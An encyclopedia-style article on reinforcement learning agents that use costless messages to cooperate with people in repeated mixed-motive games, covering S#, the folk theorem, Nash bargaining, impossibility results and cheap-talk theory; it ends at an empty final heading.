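# Reinforcement learning with signalling for cooperation between machines and people whose preferences differ

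## Repeated games, mixed motives and costless messages

Reinforcement learning with signalling is a way to build software agents that deal repeatedly with people whose preferences only partly match the ones the agent serves. The agent learns from experience which actions bring good results, and it exchanges short messages with the person. Most of the famous results in artificial intelligence involve interests that are either fully opposed or fully shared. Programs for chess, poker and Go face a player whose loss is their gain, while research on robots as teammates assumes that person and machine want the same thing. Driverless cars and trading algorithms act for one party among others who have their own plans. The best-documented design for such cases is S# (pronounced "S sharp"). *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) tested it with human players and with other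 algorithms. The ideas behind S# come mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose.

### One round of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The table lists the player's points first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
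| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Crandall and colleagues use this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and so does *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work on translating between game theory and reinforcement learning. A self-interested player does better by defecting, whatever the partner does. Defecting earns 5 points rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects. The partner can reason in the same way, so the two end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

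The players here have mixed motives because their interests are partly shared and partly opposed. Both prefer 3 points each to 1 point each, but each player's favourite outcome, 5 points against 0, is the partner's worst. If every outcome gave both players the same points, they would only need to coordinate, and if one player's gain were always the other's loss, they would have no reason to cooperate.

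### Why repetition can sustain cooperation

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game over many rounds, so an action in one round can affect the partner's later actions. If the players know which round is the last, defecting is the only sensible choice in that round. Nobody can then use the last round to reward or punish what happened in the round before, so defecting is the only sensible choice there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The games in the S# work therefore repeat for an unknown number of rounds.

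Suppose the partner follows a permanent-punishment strategy: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect forever. Let *w* be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the current one, somewhere between 0 and 1. It can stand for patience, or for the chance that there will be a next round at all. Cooperating throughout is worth

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

Defecting earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, and that simplifies to

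*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the 2 extra points a player gets by defecting against a cooperator. The denominator is the total payoff from that defection, called the temptation payoff, minus the punishment payoff. A harsher punishment would make the denominator larger and would keep a less patient partner cooperating.

Permanent punishment is one example of a trigger strategy, in which a player offers a joint plan and punishes a partner who departs from it. A gentler and better-known relative is tit-for-tat, in which a player repeats the other player's last move and so punishes one defection with one defection. Garrido-Merchán shows that this milder punishment can be exploited. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-tat gets 5 in one round and 0 in the next, for a total of 5/(1 − *w*²), which is more than steady cooperation earns whenever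 *w* is below two thirds.

| Weight on the next round | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.67 | 5.95 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.67 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.81 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.89 |

At a weight of 0.6, permanent punishment protects cooperation but tit-for-tat does not. Under permanent punishment, though, a single slip or misunderstanding leaves both players with 1 point per round for the rest of the game. When players' observations of each other's moves are noisy, any rule that punishes defection will sometimes punish a partner who cooperated.

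### The folk theorem, or too many possible bargains

The maximin value is the payoff a player can secure whatever the partner does. In the running example, a player who cooperates might get 0, while a player who defects gets at least 1, so the maximin value is 1 for each. No player would accept less than that for long, even under threat.

If both players care enough about the future, they can sustain any pair of average payoffs that some mixture of the four outcomes could produce and that gives each of them more than the maximin value. There are strategies that achieve this and leave neither player able to gain by deviating. This result is called the folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone published it. The version that Garrido-Merchán quotes also assumes that each player sees exactly what the other did and that both can observe a common random draw,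 such as a coin toss.

An average of three points each satisfies the theorem. So does a lopsided arrangement in which one player averages 4.3 and the other 1.01, barely more than the second player could get by defecting forever. No mixture of the four outcomes can give the first player more than about 4.33 while the second gets 1.01. Mutual defection in every round also remains an equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows that repetition makes cooperation possible, but not which arrangement two particular players will settle on or whether it will be a good one.

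If a learning program defects when the weight on the future is 0.4 and cooperates when it is 0.6, the difference may reflect only the threshold of 0.5. As Garrido-Merchán argues, a reported cooperation rate depends at least as much on that weight and on how much of the past the program can remember as on the learning rule that the experimenters meant to test.

### Which bargain counts as cooperation

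In the Prisoner's Dilemma "cooperate" is the name of an action. Many other games have no action of that name, so anyone who compares behaviour across games needs a general definition. Crandall and colleagues define mutual cooperation as play of the Nash bargaining solution: the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over their maximin values. With a maximin value of 1 for each, the main candidates look like this:

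| Pattern of play | Average payoffs | Gains over 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate in every round | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| The players take turns exploiting each other | 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.25 |
| One player defects every second round, the other never does | 4, 1.5 | 3, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both defect in every round | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Steady cooperation scores (3 − 1)(3 − 1) = 4, higher than taking turns, which scores (2.5 − 1)(2.5 − 1) = 2.25. Permanent exploitation, which gives one player 5 and the other 0, is excluded because the exploited player could do better alone.

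The mathematician John Nash derived the product from four conditions. No other option should make one player better off without making the other worse off. The solution should also treat players in identical positions identically, stay the same when options the players would not have chosen are removed, and not depend on the units in which either player's points are measured. The last condition is useful when one player is a person and the other a machine, because nobody has to decide how many machine points equal one human point. Doubling all of one player's points doubles every product in the table and leaves the ranking unchanged.

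Other definitions are defensible. The egalitarian solution maximises the smaller of the two gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Both agree with the Nash solution on 3 points each in the running example, because the game is symmetric, but the three solutions diverge when the players differ. When a risk-neutral player and a particular risk-averse one divide a pie in one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, the Nash solution gives the risk-neutral player two thirds of it and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution about 62 per cent. Crandall and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation comes in degrees and say that they adopted the Nash definition for simplicity. They also report a correlation of 0.909 between the share of rounds at the Nash solution and players' payoffs in their third study with human players. This is good evidence that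 the measure tracks success in points, but it doesn't show whether the players considered the outcome fair.

### Rounds with several moves

In a repeated stochastic game, each round can move through several stages. At each stage both players act and receive rewards, and their joint action determines the next stage, possibly with some chance involved. The round ends at a goal stage, and a new one begins from the start. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the special case with one stage, so each round is a single simultaneous choice.

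The Block Game illustrates what the extra stages add. Two players share nine blocks and take turns picking until each holds three. A valid set scores the sum of the numbers on its blocks, and an invalid set loses points. According to *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the 2018 article, the players can split the blocks evenly for 18 points each, or one can collect the most valuable set, all the squares, for 40 points while the other gets 10. If they take turns collecting the squares, they average 25 points each, which is the Nash bargaining solution. This makes alternating the best arrangement here, although it was inferior in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

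It also makes the partner's behaviour harder to read. A round that ends 40 to 10 looks the same whether the partner is exploiting the other player or taking the first turn in a fair rotation. The other player has to wait for the next round to find out, unless one of them says something.

### Messages that cost nothing

In game theory, "cheap talk" means messages that are costless, non-binding and unverifiable. "I'll cooperate if you do" is cheap talk because the player loses nothing by sending it and remains free to defect. Economists usually reserve "signalling" for costly messages, particularly those whose cost differs between senders. For example, a degree can inform an employer about ability if earning it takes so much more effort for weak students than for capable ones that weak students don't find it worthwhile. The S# literature uses "signal" more loosely, for messages that are costless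 and non-binding, so "signalling" in this field generally means cheap talk.

In the games that Crandall and colleagues study, each player may send messages at the start of a round, chosen from a fixed list of speech acts such as proposals, threats and praise. Each player sends any messages before seeing the partner's, and then both act.

Costless messages do not change the payoffs. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the players have promised, so two players who care only about their points should ignore the messages. Messages can be more useful in a repeated game because, by the folk theorem, the game has many equilibria and the players have to settle on the same one. A message such as "Let's take turns, you first" can replace what might otherwise be many low-scoring rounds of trial and error. Whether the partner has any reason to believe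 the message depends on how far the two players' interests overlap, which is the subject of a separate body of theory.

### Learning from reward, and choosing among experts

In reinforcement learning, a learner finds out which actions earn reward by trying them, without being told the right one. It observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its estimate of that action's value in that situation, counting later rewards as well as the immediate one. Over many trials it shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates, but it still tries others occasionally because it cannot evaluate an action it never takes.

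This works well against a partner whose strategy never changes. Tit-for-tat is an easy case because the partner copies the learner's last move, so the learner has only two situations to evaluate. At a weight of 0.6, the best policy is to defect when the partner is about to cooperate and cooperate when the partner is about to defect, which produces the alternation in the earlier table. At 0.8, the best policy is to cooperate every time. People, however, change their behaviour, partly in response to the learner, so estimates from the first ten rounds may no longer match how they play. Ordinary reinforcement learning is also slow. Crandall and colleagues note that many machine-learning algorithms begin to cooperate in repeated games only after thousands of rounds, if they ever do.

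An expert algorithm reduces the task to learning which of several "experts" to follow. Each expert is a ready-made strategy or a small learning algorithm. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the set might contain "always defect", tit-for-tat and permanent punishment. The learner follows one expert for a few rounds, notes the average payoff, and then stays or switches. After ten rounds of this game there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, too many for a learner to work out the best reply to each in the time a person will allow. Choosing among a handful of experts is feasible in that time. Good experts must be supplied for every new game, and S++, the expert algorithm underneath S#, computes them from a description of the game.

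### The goal set in 2018

Crandall and colleagues require three properties of such an agent. *Generality* means performing well across a wide variety of games. *Flexibility* means forming good working relationships with people and machines without knowing beforehand how they behave, which includes deterring partners who would exploit it and getting distrustful partners to cooperate. *Learning speed* means doing all this within a few rounds when playing with people. The 2017 preprint lists a fourth property, the ability to communicate at a level that people understand, but the published article treats messages as a means of meeting the other three requirements. Both versions concern two players with full information about the game, and the article leaves larger groups, hidden information and payoffs that change from round to round to later work.

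Any one of the three is fairly easy to achieve if the other two do not matter. An agent that always cooperates immediately earns 3 points a round with a willing partner, but it earns 0 a round against a partner who always defects. Permanent punishment limits that loss, but after an early misunderstanding with a well-meaning person, both players earn only 1 point a round until the game ends. A learner that starts with no assumptions can in principle adapt to either partner in any game, but a person will probably stop playing long before it does.

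## Why cooperation is hard when preferences differ

It is hard for a machine to be general, flexible and quick to learn all at once, for four reasons. First, its partner is learning too. Second, several bargains are stable, and the players rank them differently. Third, a player who is generous invites exploitation, but punishing the partner can start a feud. Fourth, people allow the machine only a few dozen rounds to learn. Cooperation is harder still if the players disagree about what is fair or do not know each other's payoffs.

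### The partner is learning too

Suppose two learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma both play tit-for-tat and earn 3 points a round. Always cooperating earns the same against tit-for-tat, so nothing stops one of them from drifting into it and losing the habit of retaliating. The other can then earn 5 points a round by always defecting. The first learner now does better to retaliate again, which gives the second a reason to go back to cooperating, and the cycle can start over. Each change is a sensible reply to the other player's recent behaviour. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) examines learners with just these three strategies and cites earlier work in which players who learned from each other never settled down. Their behaviour cycled regularly in some games and was chaotic in others.

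*Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) gives three aims for an agent whose preferences differ from its partner's: limit its losses, play well against the partner's current strategy, and influence what the partner does later. These aims conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, defecting is the best immediate reply to a cooperator, but it teaches the cooperator to stop cooperating.

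Cooperation can survive when both sides are learning. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) disturbed simulated populations of learners to see whether they would return to generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that forgives some defections. None of the learners recovered full reciprocity in any of 500 simulations when they all adapted at the same speed, but all of them always did when their speeds differed, because the slow learners kept rewarding cooperation while the others adjusted. This gives reason to doubt that the fastest-adapting agent is always the best partner, although the result comes from populations rather than from one person and one machine.

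### Bargains that the players rank differently

Two games from *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018) show why agreeing to cooperate solves only part of the problem. In the first, Chicken, each player can insist or yield.

| | Partner insists | Partner yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Player insists** | 0, 0 | 100, 33 |
| **Player yields** | 33, 100 | 84, 84 |

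A player who yields gets at least 33 points, the maximin value. If both yield, each gets 84, the Nash bargaining solution. Sustaining this cooperation takes little patience. A player who switches to insisting gains 16 points once, but if the partner insists from then on, the player can get at most 33 a round. By the formula for permanent punishment, cooperation is worthwhile if players give the next round a weight of at least (100 − 84)/(100 − 33), or about 0.24, compared with 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

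The lopsided outcomes are also stable, even when players are impatient. Against a partner who is certain to insist, yielding earns 33 and insisting earns 0. A player who never yields can therefore collect 100 a round if the partner responds sensibly by yielding. The partner can instead fight by insisting too. Compared with submitting, the partner loses 33 points in each round of fighting and gains 51 in each round of fair play afterwards, so ten rounds of fighting are worthwhile if at least seven fair rounds follow. The player who never yields has more to lose. Compared with settling for 84 a round, that player loses 84 points in each round of fighting and gains only 16 in each later round in which the partner yields. A long fight is bad for both, but each would prefer the other to give in.

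In the second, the Alternator Game, each side has three actions.

| | Partner chooses X | Partner chooses Y | Partner chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses A** | 0, 0 | 35, 70 | 100, 40 |
| **Player chooses B** | 70, 35 | 10, 10 | 45, 30 |
| **Player chooses C** | 40, 100 | 30, 45 | 40, 40 |

If both players repeat the same actions every round, the best equal payoff they can get is 40 each, from C and Z. Players who alternate between A with Z and C with X each get 100 in one round and 40 in the other, an average of 70. A learner that looks for its best single action cannot find this arrangement, because the right action depends on whose turn it is to get 100.

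Even two players who both want to take turns have to settle who goes first. If both try for the 100 points, they play A and X and get nothing. If both wait, they play C and Z and get 40 each. Players also have a reason to break the rotation. A player whose turn it is to accept 40 can get 70 by switching from C to B, which leaves the partner with 35 instead of 100. The outcomes 70/35 and 35/70 come from the only fixed pairs of actions in which neither player gains by changing alone. Two players could easily end up alternating between those outcomes, for an average of 52.5 each. This looks fair, but each player gets 17.5 points a round less than they would by alternating between 100 and 40.

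### Too generous or too strict

Oudah and colleagues write that players in all these games must decide whether to try to cooperate, exploit their partner, or defend themselves against exploitation. The partner sees only the action and has to guess which of these the player intended.

Strict retaliation works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects by mistake, they go on retaliating against each other in alternate rounds. Each alternates between 5 points and 0, averaging 2.5 a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. A second mistake may restore cooperation, or it may leave both players defecting for 1 point a round.

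Forgiveness ends such feuds, but a partner can exploit it. Let *g* be the probability that a player forgives a defection. A partner who defects in every second round gets 5 points in those rounds and an average of 3*g* in the others, or (5 + 3*g*)/2 per round. This is more than the 3 points from steady cooperation when *g* exceeds one third. A patient partner will therefore cooperate with someone who forgives one defection in four and exploit someone who forgives one in two. The same calculation for Chicken gives a limit of about 0.69, so a level of forgiveness that is safe in one game can lose points in another.

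### Too few rounds

The first study in which Crandall and colleagues paired people with learning algorithms used games of 50 or more rounds, which is long for a person but very short for a learning algorithm. In the Alternator Game, an algorithm that chooses its action based on the previous round's outcome has 27 values to estimate, one for each combination of nine possible outcomes and three actions. Trying each action only twice after each outcome takes at least 54 rounds. By then the partner has probably changed strategy, partly because so many of the algorithm's trial actions looked to them like aggression or carelessness.

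### What no learner can guarantee

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every possible adaptive partner, even in a game that never ends.

Alice is the learner and Bob is her partner. Alice knows her own payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, but not Bob's strategy. She has a list of options, and in the main proof each option is one action to repeat forever. Her shortfall, which the paper calls adaptive regret, is the long-run average payoff she would have earned by following the best option from the start, minus the average she actually earns. The first average accounts for how Bob would have behaved differently.

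The result is easy to show if Bob can behave in any way. One possible Bob is pleased if Alice starts with her first action, but switches permanently to a poor reply if she ever tries her second. Another possible Bob is pleased if she starts with her second action and punishes her first in the same way. Alice cannot test which Bob she faces without risking permanent punishment, so she can only guess.

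Loftin and Oliehoek therefore assume that Bob forgives. Whatever has happened so far, if Alice commits to one option forever, her average payoff approaches a value that does not depend on her earlier mistakes. They call such a partner "open-ended". The game is also as friendly as possible: Alice and Bob each pick one of *N* actions, and Alice gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For *N* of at least 3 and any algorithm Alice might use, there is still an open-ended Bob who leaves her with a shortfall of at least

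½ [(*N* − 2)/*N* − δ]²,

where δ can be as small as one likes. This comes to about 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches one half as the number of actions grows.

The proof depends on whether Alice ever stops exploring. Suppose first that her algorithm eventually settles on one action. Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. He then starts to reward the action she was least likely to settle on, by copying it whenever she has just played it. That action would have earned her an average of 1, but she has most likely settled on another, so she matches Bob's random moves only one time in *N*.

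Now suppose that she never stops exploring. Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with her current action, plays at random for that long, and plans to match her from then on. She nearly always switches before he starts matching her. She would have averaged 1 by committing to any action, but she averages about 1/*N* and never sees evidence that staying would earn her more. An algorithm that might do either, for instance by tossing a coin at the start, does badly against at least one of these two Bobs.

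Partners can cause this kind of trouble without any ill will. In fictitious play, a simple learning rule, a player gives the best reply to the other player's average behaviour so far. If Alice has played one action for 1,000 rounds and then changes, Bob, if he learns this way, needs about 1,000 rounds of the new action before he follows. If Alice tests the new action for less time than that, it will look worthless to her.

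The theorem describes a worst case, in which Bob knows Alice's algorithm and tailors his play to it. People are unlikely to do this. If Alice's algorithm may or may not settle, Bob's strategy may even be impossible for a computer to carry out, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learner could succeed against every computable, open-ended partner. The result therefore shows that a designer has to assume something about how people behave, but not that machines cannot learn to cooperate with them.

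### Assumptions that bring learning back

One solution is to assume that the partner's memory is limited, so that some fixed number of rounds is always enough to estimate an option's long-run value, whatever happened earlier. An algorithm that tests its options over longer and longer stretches can then do as well as the best option. But this assumption excludes many natural ways of learning, including fictitious play with an unlimited memory. Loftin and Oliehoek would rather assume that Bob adapts only when he has a reason to. He might choose the simplest strategy that does best given his beliefs about Alice, or reason only a few steps deep about what she expects of him. They did not turn either idea into an algorithm with a guarantee.

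A follow-up, *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024), considers a population of partners who already cooperate with each other in games of fixed length, without knowing each other's payoffs. Any two members reach an efficient equilibrium, and every member does nearly as well as the best single action would have done against the other player's moves. A newcomer can still fail to cooperate with them. The members might use a handshake, an opening sequence of moves from which each player learns what the other wants. If the newcomer gets the handshake wrong, its partner retreats to a cautious strategy and may never reveal its preferences.

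Records of members playing one another make learning possible again. The agent copies a typical member for the first few rounds, until they reach a good arrangement, and then commits to a strategy that gives the partner no reason to want a worse one. Copying a short opening takes far less data than copying a whole game. With three actions, the main term in Loftin and colleagues' bound is 3¹², about 530,000, for a five-round opening, and 3¹⁰², a 49-digit number, for a full game of 50 rounds.

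Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, apply the same reasoning to office assistants built on language models. In their hypothetical example, an assistant trained on conversations between employees allocates work unfairly, so staff stop mentioning their personal constraints. People in the training conversations may never have done this, so the assistant has not learned to ask about them. Çelikok and colleagues conclude that imitation alone may be the wrong training objective. They argue this mathematically and do not test it with a working assistant.

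The guarantee in both papers is weak because it compares the partner's payoff only with what the partner would get in the single-round efficient equilibrium that is worst for it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that equilibrium is mutual defection, and in Chicken it is the one where the partner yields and the agent does not. An agent that took 100 in every round and left its partner 33 would still meet the guarantee. The method can help an agent join an existing convention, but it does not protect the partner from an unfair one.

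### Disagreement about what is fair

Chicken and the Alternator Game are symmetric, so two players who both want to be fair have an obvious outcome to aim for. Real interactions are often less symmetric. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two people who want to go to a concert together. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they go to different concerts, they get nothing.

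| Principle | Choice | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Always Bach | 4, 1 |
| Best result for the worse-off player | Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
| Largest product of payoffs (Nash) | Toss a coin each time | 3, 1.5 |

All three principles are impartial, and neither party gains if they go to different concerts. If they fail to cooperate, their disagreement is the only cause.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them up. Some used LOLA, a learning method that accounts for how an agent's own moves affect what its partner learns. Others used a variant of tit-for-tat that derives a cooperative plan from a chosen principle and punishes departures from that plan. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, the paired agents typically cooperated. In the concert game and an asymmetric version of the coin game, pairs that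 followed the same principle did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs that followed different principles did much worse.

In the asymmetric coin game, tit-for-tat agents also punished partners who didn't deserve it. Always collecting shared coins together gives the largest total but favours one player, so a principle that gives weight to equality lets the other player occasionally take a private coin. The tit-for-tat agents classed some moves as defection and retaliated, even though the partner was following its own impartial principle.

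To reduce coordination failures, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable principles. Before punishing a partner, the agent checks whether the partner's behaviour fits another principle on the list. If it does, the agent picks again from the list. Coordination then failed only between agents whose lists had nothing in common. Accepting more principles lets an agent cooperate with more partners, but it also lets more partners take advantage of it, a weakness familiar from Chicken. For example, an agent that accepts two principles ends up with its partner's favourite if the partner accepts only that one.

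*Fairness over Equality* (2026) finds a similar fault in training methods that make agents averse to unequal rewards. When one role offers higher rewards than another, these methods can penalise an agent that is cooperating fully, and the agent with lower rewards may defect to close the gap. The paper corrects this error by measuring where each agent's reward falls between its own lowest and highest possible rewards before comparing agents. But this correction is itself another principle of fairness, and it settles disputes only among agents that all adopt it.

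### Not knowing what the partner wants

Stastny and colleagues assume that each agent knows the other's payoffs, but they admit that this may be unrealistic, since people do not always disclose their preferences honestly. An example from Crandall and Goodrich shows how much this assumption matters. A player chooses between *a* and *b*, the partner chooses between *c* and *d*, and the player sees only the second column of the table.

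| Actions | Player's payoff | Partner's payoff if interests are opposed | If interests are shared | If motives are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *c* | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| *a*, *d* | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| *b*, *c* | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| *b*, *d* | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If interests are opposed or shared, the player should choose *a*. If motives are mixed, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the player and partner could earn 0.7 and 0.6 by playing *b* and *d*. The player can only partly tell these cases apart by watching the partner. A partner who keeps playing *c* may have opposed interests, or may be wary but willing to cooperate if the player went first. To find out, the player has to play *b*, which earns 0 instead of 0.3 each time the partner still plays *c*.

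Crandall and Goodrich built M-Qubed, a reinforcement learner for this situation that does not observe its partner's payoffs. They proved that its long-run average payoff is at least its maximin value. It came close to the Nash bargaining solution in many games against copies of itself, but a copy is easier to cooperate with than most partners.

Agents that can talk do not always ask about each other's preferences. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), language models negotiated over shared resources for projects with different needs. They requested identical amounts in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and 48.8 per cent of those rounds ended with a worse joint result than the models could have reached. The paper attributes this to a habit of proposing an equal split instead of asking which resources the other side could spare. Rounds with both identical requests and a worse result made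 up only 6.1 per cent of the total, so the habit explains a small part of what went wrong.

One party may also lie when asked about its preferences. In the concert game, the second player could claim that Bach is worth 0 to them instead of 1. If the two have agreed to maximise the product of their payoffs, this claim changes the choice from a coin toss to Stravinsky every time and raises the second player's true average payoff from 1.5 to 2.

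## What costless messages can change when interests conflict

The concert-goer who claims that Bach is worth nothing to them would gain from saying so whether or not it was true, so a sensible listener learns nothing from the claim. But costless messages can sometimes be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that a costless message can still affect the speaker's payoff, because the listener acts on it. A listener who believes a lie will probably choose badly, and when the two players' interests overlap enough, the speaker suffers too. The speaker then has a reason to tell the truth, and the listener has a reason to believe it.

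### What the speaker knows

Farrell and Rabin imagine an applicant who knows her own ability and an employer who doesn't. The employer has a demanding job, which suits an able applicant, and an undemanding one, which suits a less able applicant. If the applicant is happiest in the job that suits her, she will describe herself honestly. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the employer has to ignore the claim. In Farrell and Rabin's numbers, an employer who thinks both levels of ability equally likely does best to offer the undemanding job. An able applicant then gets 0 points instead of 2, because she can't show that she is telling the truth.

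Between these extremes, some information can get through. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. In the standard example, the speaker knows a number *t*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener hears a message, chooses an action *a*, and loses (*a* − *t*)². The speaker loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)², so the speaker's preferred action is higher than the listener's by *b*. Both players know this bias, which measures how far their interests conflict.

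Exact reports cannot work here. If the listener believed them, the speaker would add *b* to the truth. If the listener subtracted *b* to compensate, the speaker would add 2*b*, and so on. Vague messages can work, because exaggerating may move the listener's action further than the speaker wants. With a bias of 1/20, the speaker can say "low" for numbers below 0.13, "middle" up to 0.47 and "high" above that. The listener responds with the midpoint of each range: 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A speaker who knows that the number is 0.25 wants an action of 0.30 and gets it by honestly saying "middle", while saying "high" would produce 0.73, far more than the speaker wants.

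A speaker whose number lies exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages, or speakers near the border would switch. This condition makes each range wider than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* ranges, the extra widths add up to 2*bN*(*N* − 1), and this must leave some room for the lowest range. *N* distinguishable messages are therefore possible only if

2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1.

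| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Listener's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.003 |

The speaker's average loss is the listener's plus *b*², so both gain from more precise communication. At a bias of 1/20, the speaker loses about 0.018 on average, but would lose only 0.0025 if the listener always knew the exact number. Before learning the number, the speaker would therefore accept a binding commitment to report it honestly, but cheap talk provides no way to make one.

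In theory, two players can fail to communicate even when honesty would benefit both. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to make messages informative, and the listener is then right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd for people who share a language, since people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the message. Programs that have to learn the meaning of their messages from scratch have no usual meaning to start from.

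### What the speaker plans to do

Players in the S# studies know each other's payoffs, so messages about plans are more useful to them than messages about preferences. Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together and can choose from several equally good restaurants. If Susan names one and expects Roberto to believe her, she wants to go there herself, which makes her message *self-committing*. It is also *self-signalling*, meaning that she wants Roberto to believe it only if it is true.

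In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the message "I'll cooperate" gives the listener no reason to expect cooperation. The speaker earns more by defecting whatever the listener does, and wants the listener to cooperate whether or not the message is true.

The stag hunt lies between these two games. Two hunters each choose whether to go after a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or settle for rabbits.

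| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Player hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Player hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The message "I'll hunt stag" is self-committing because, if the listener believes it and hunts the stag, the speaker gets 9 points for doing the same and 8 for catching rabbits. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits would send the same message. That hunter gets 8 points if the other hunts the stag and 7 if both catch rabbits. The message therefore gives no information about the speaker's plan. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, describes the resulting dispute. Joseph Farrell had suggested that listeners should believe any self-committing message, while Aumann argued that it must also be self-signalling. This matters to the listener because hunting the stag is the better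 choice only if the partner is at least 7/8 likely to do the same.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the objection on students in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing partners. One player in each pair marked on a slip of paper which action they intended to take before both players acted. Across three versions of the stag hunt, pairs reached the best outcome 86 per cent of the time with messages, and between 13 and 21 per cent of the time without them, depending on the version. Charness also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same slips to check whether the students simply felt bound by what they had written. They did not feel bound, since senders promised to cooperate in 79 per cent of games but both players cooperated in only 2 games out of 90.

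Aumann's argument fit the evidence better when senders had to choose their action before writing the message. Results in the stag hunt were then not dramatically different from those without messages. Farrell had predicted that the order might matter, because a player who has already decided to hunt rabbits has an obvious reason to mislead.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) found more support for Aumann in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, where both players sent messages. According to Charness, players who had both announced the risky action chose it 96 per cent of the time in a game where a player choosing the safe action did not care what the partner did. They chose it 50 per cent of the time in a game where such a player wanted the partner to take the risk. But the second game also required more confidence in the partner, seven eighths rather than four fifths, so the motive to mislead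 may not explain the whole difference.

### Messages that cancel out

In the concert game, "I'm going to hear Bach" and "I'm going to hear Stravinsky" are each self-committing and self-signalling. But if each player announces their own favourite, the messages conflict and don't help the players meet.

*Communication in Games*, Agranov's survey of experiments, describes a 1989 study of a game like this one. Pairs coordinated 48 per cent of the time without messages, 55 per cent when both players could send one, and 95 per cent when only one player could. One-way messages work because they settle which player gets the outcome they prefer, so they help little if the aim is a fair result.

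Messages help even less in Chicken. In a single round, "I'll yield if you will" is not self-committing, since a player who expects the partner to yield gets 100 by insisting and only 84 by yielding. "I'm going to insist" is self-committing, but a player who plans to yield also wants the partner to believe it, because the partner would then yield, raising the player's payoff from 33 to 84. Agranov cites an experiment with different payoffs in which one-way messages raised the share of pairs where exactly one player yielded only from 48 to 53 per cent.

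Longer conversations limit how badly a player can do. Farrell and Rabin cite a proof that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least the payoff from the other's favourite equilibrium in any plausible outcome, since at worst a player can give up and say "You choose." In the concert game this guarantees the first player 2 points and the second player 1. That is better than missing each other, but it does not protect a player against a stubborn partner.

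### How repetition makes promises worth keeping

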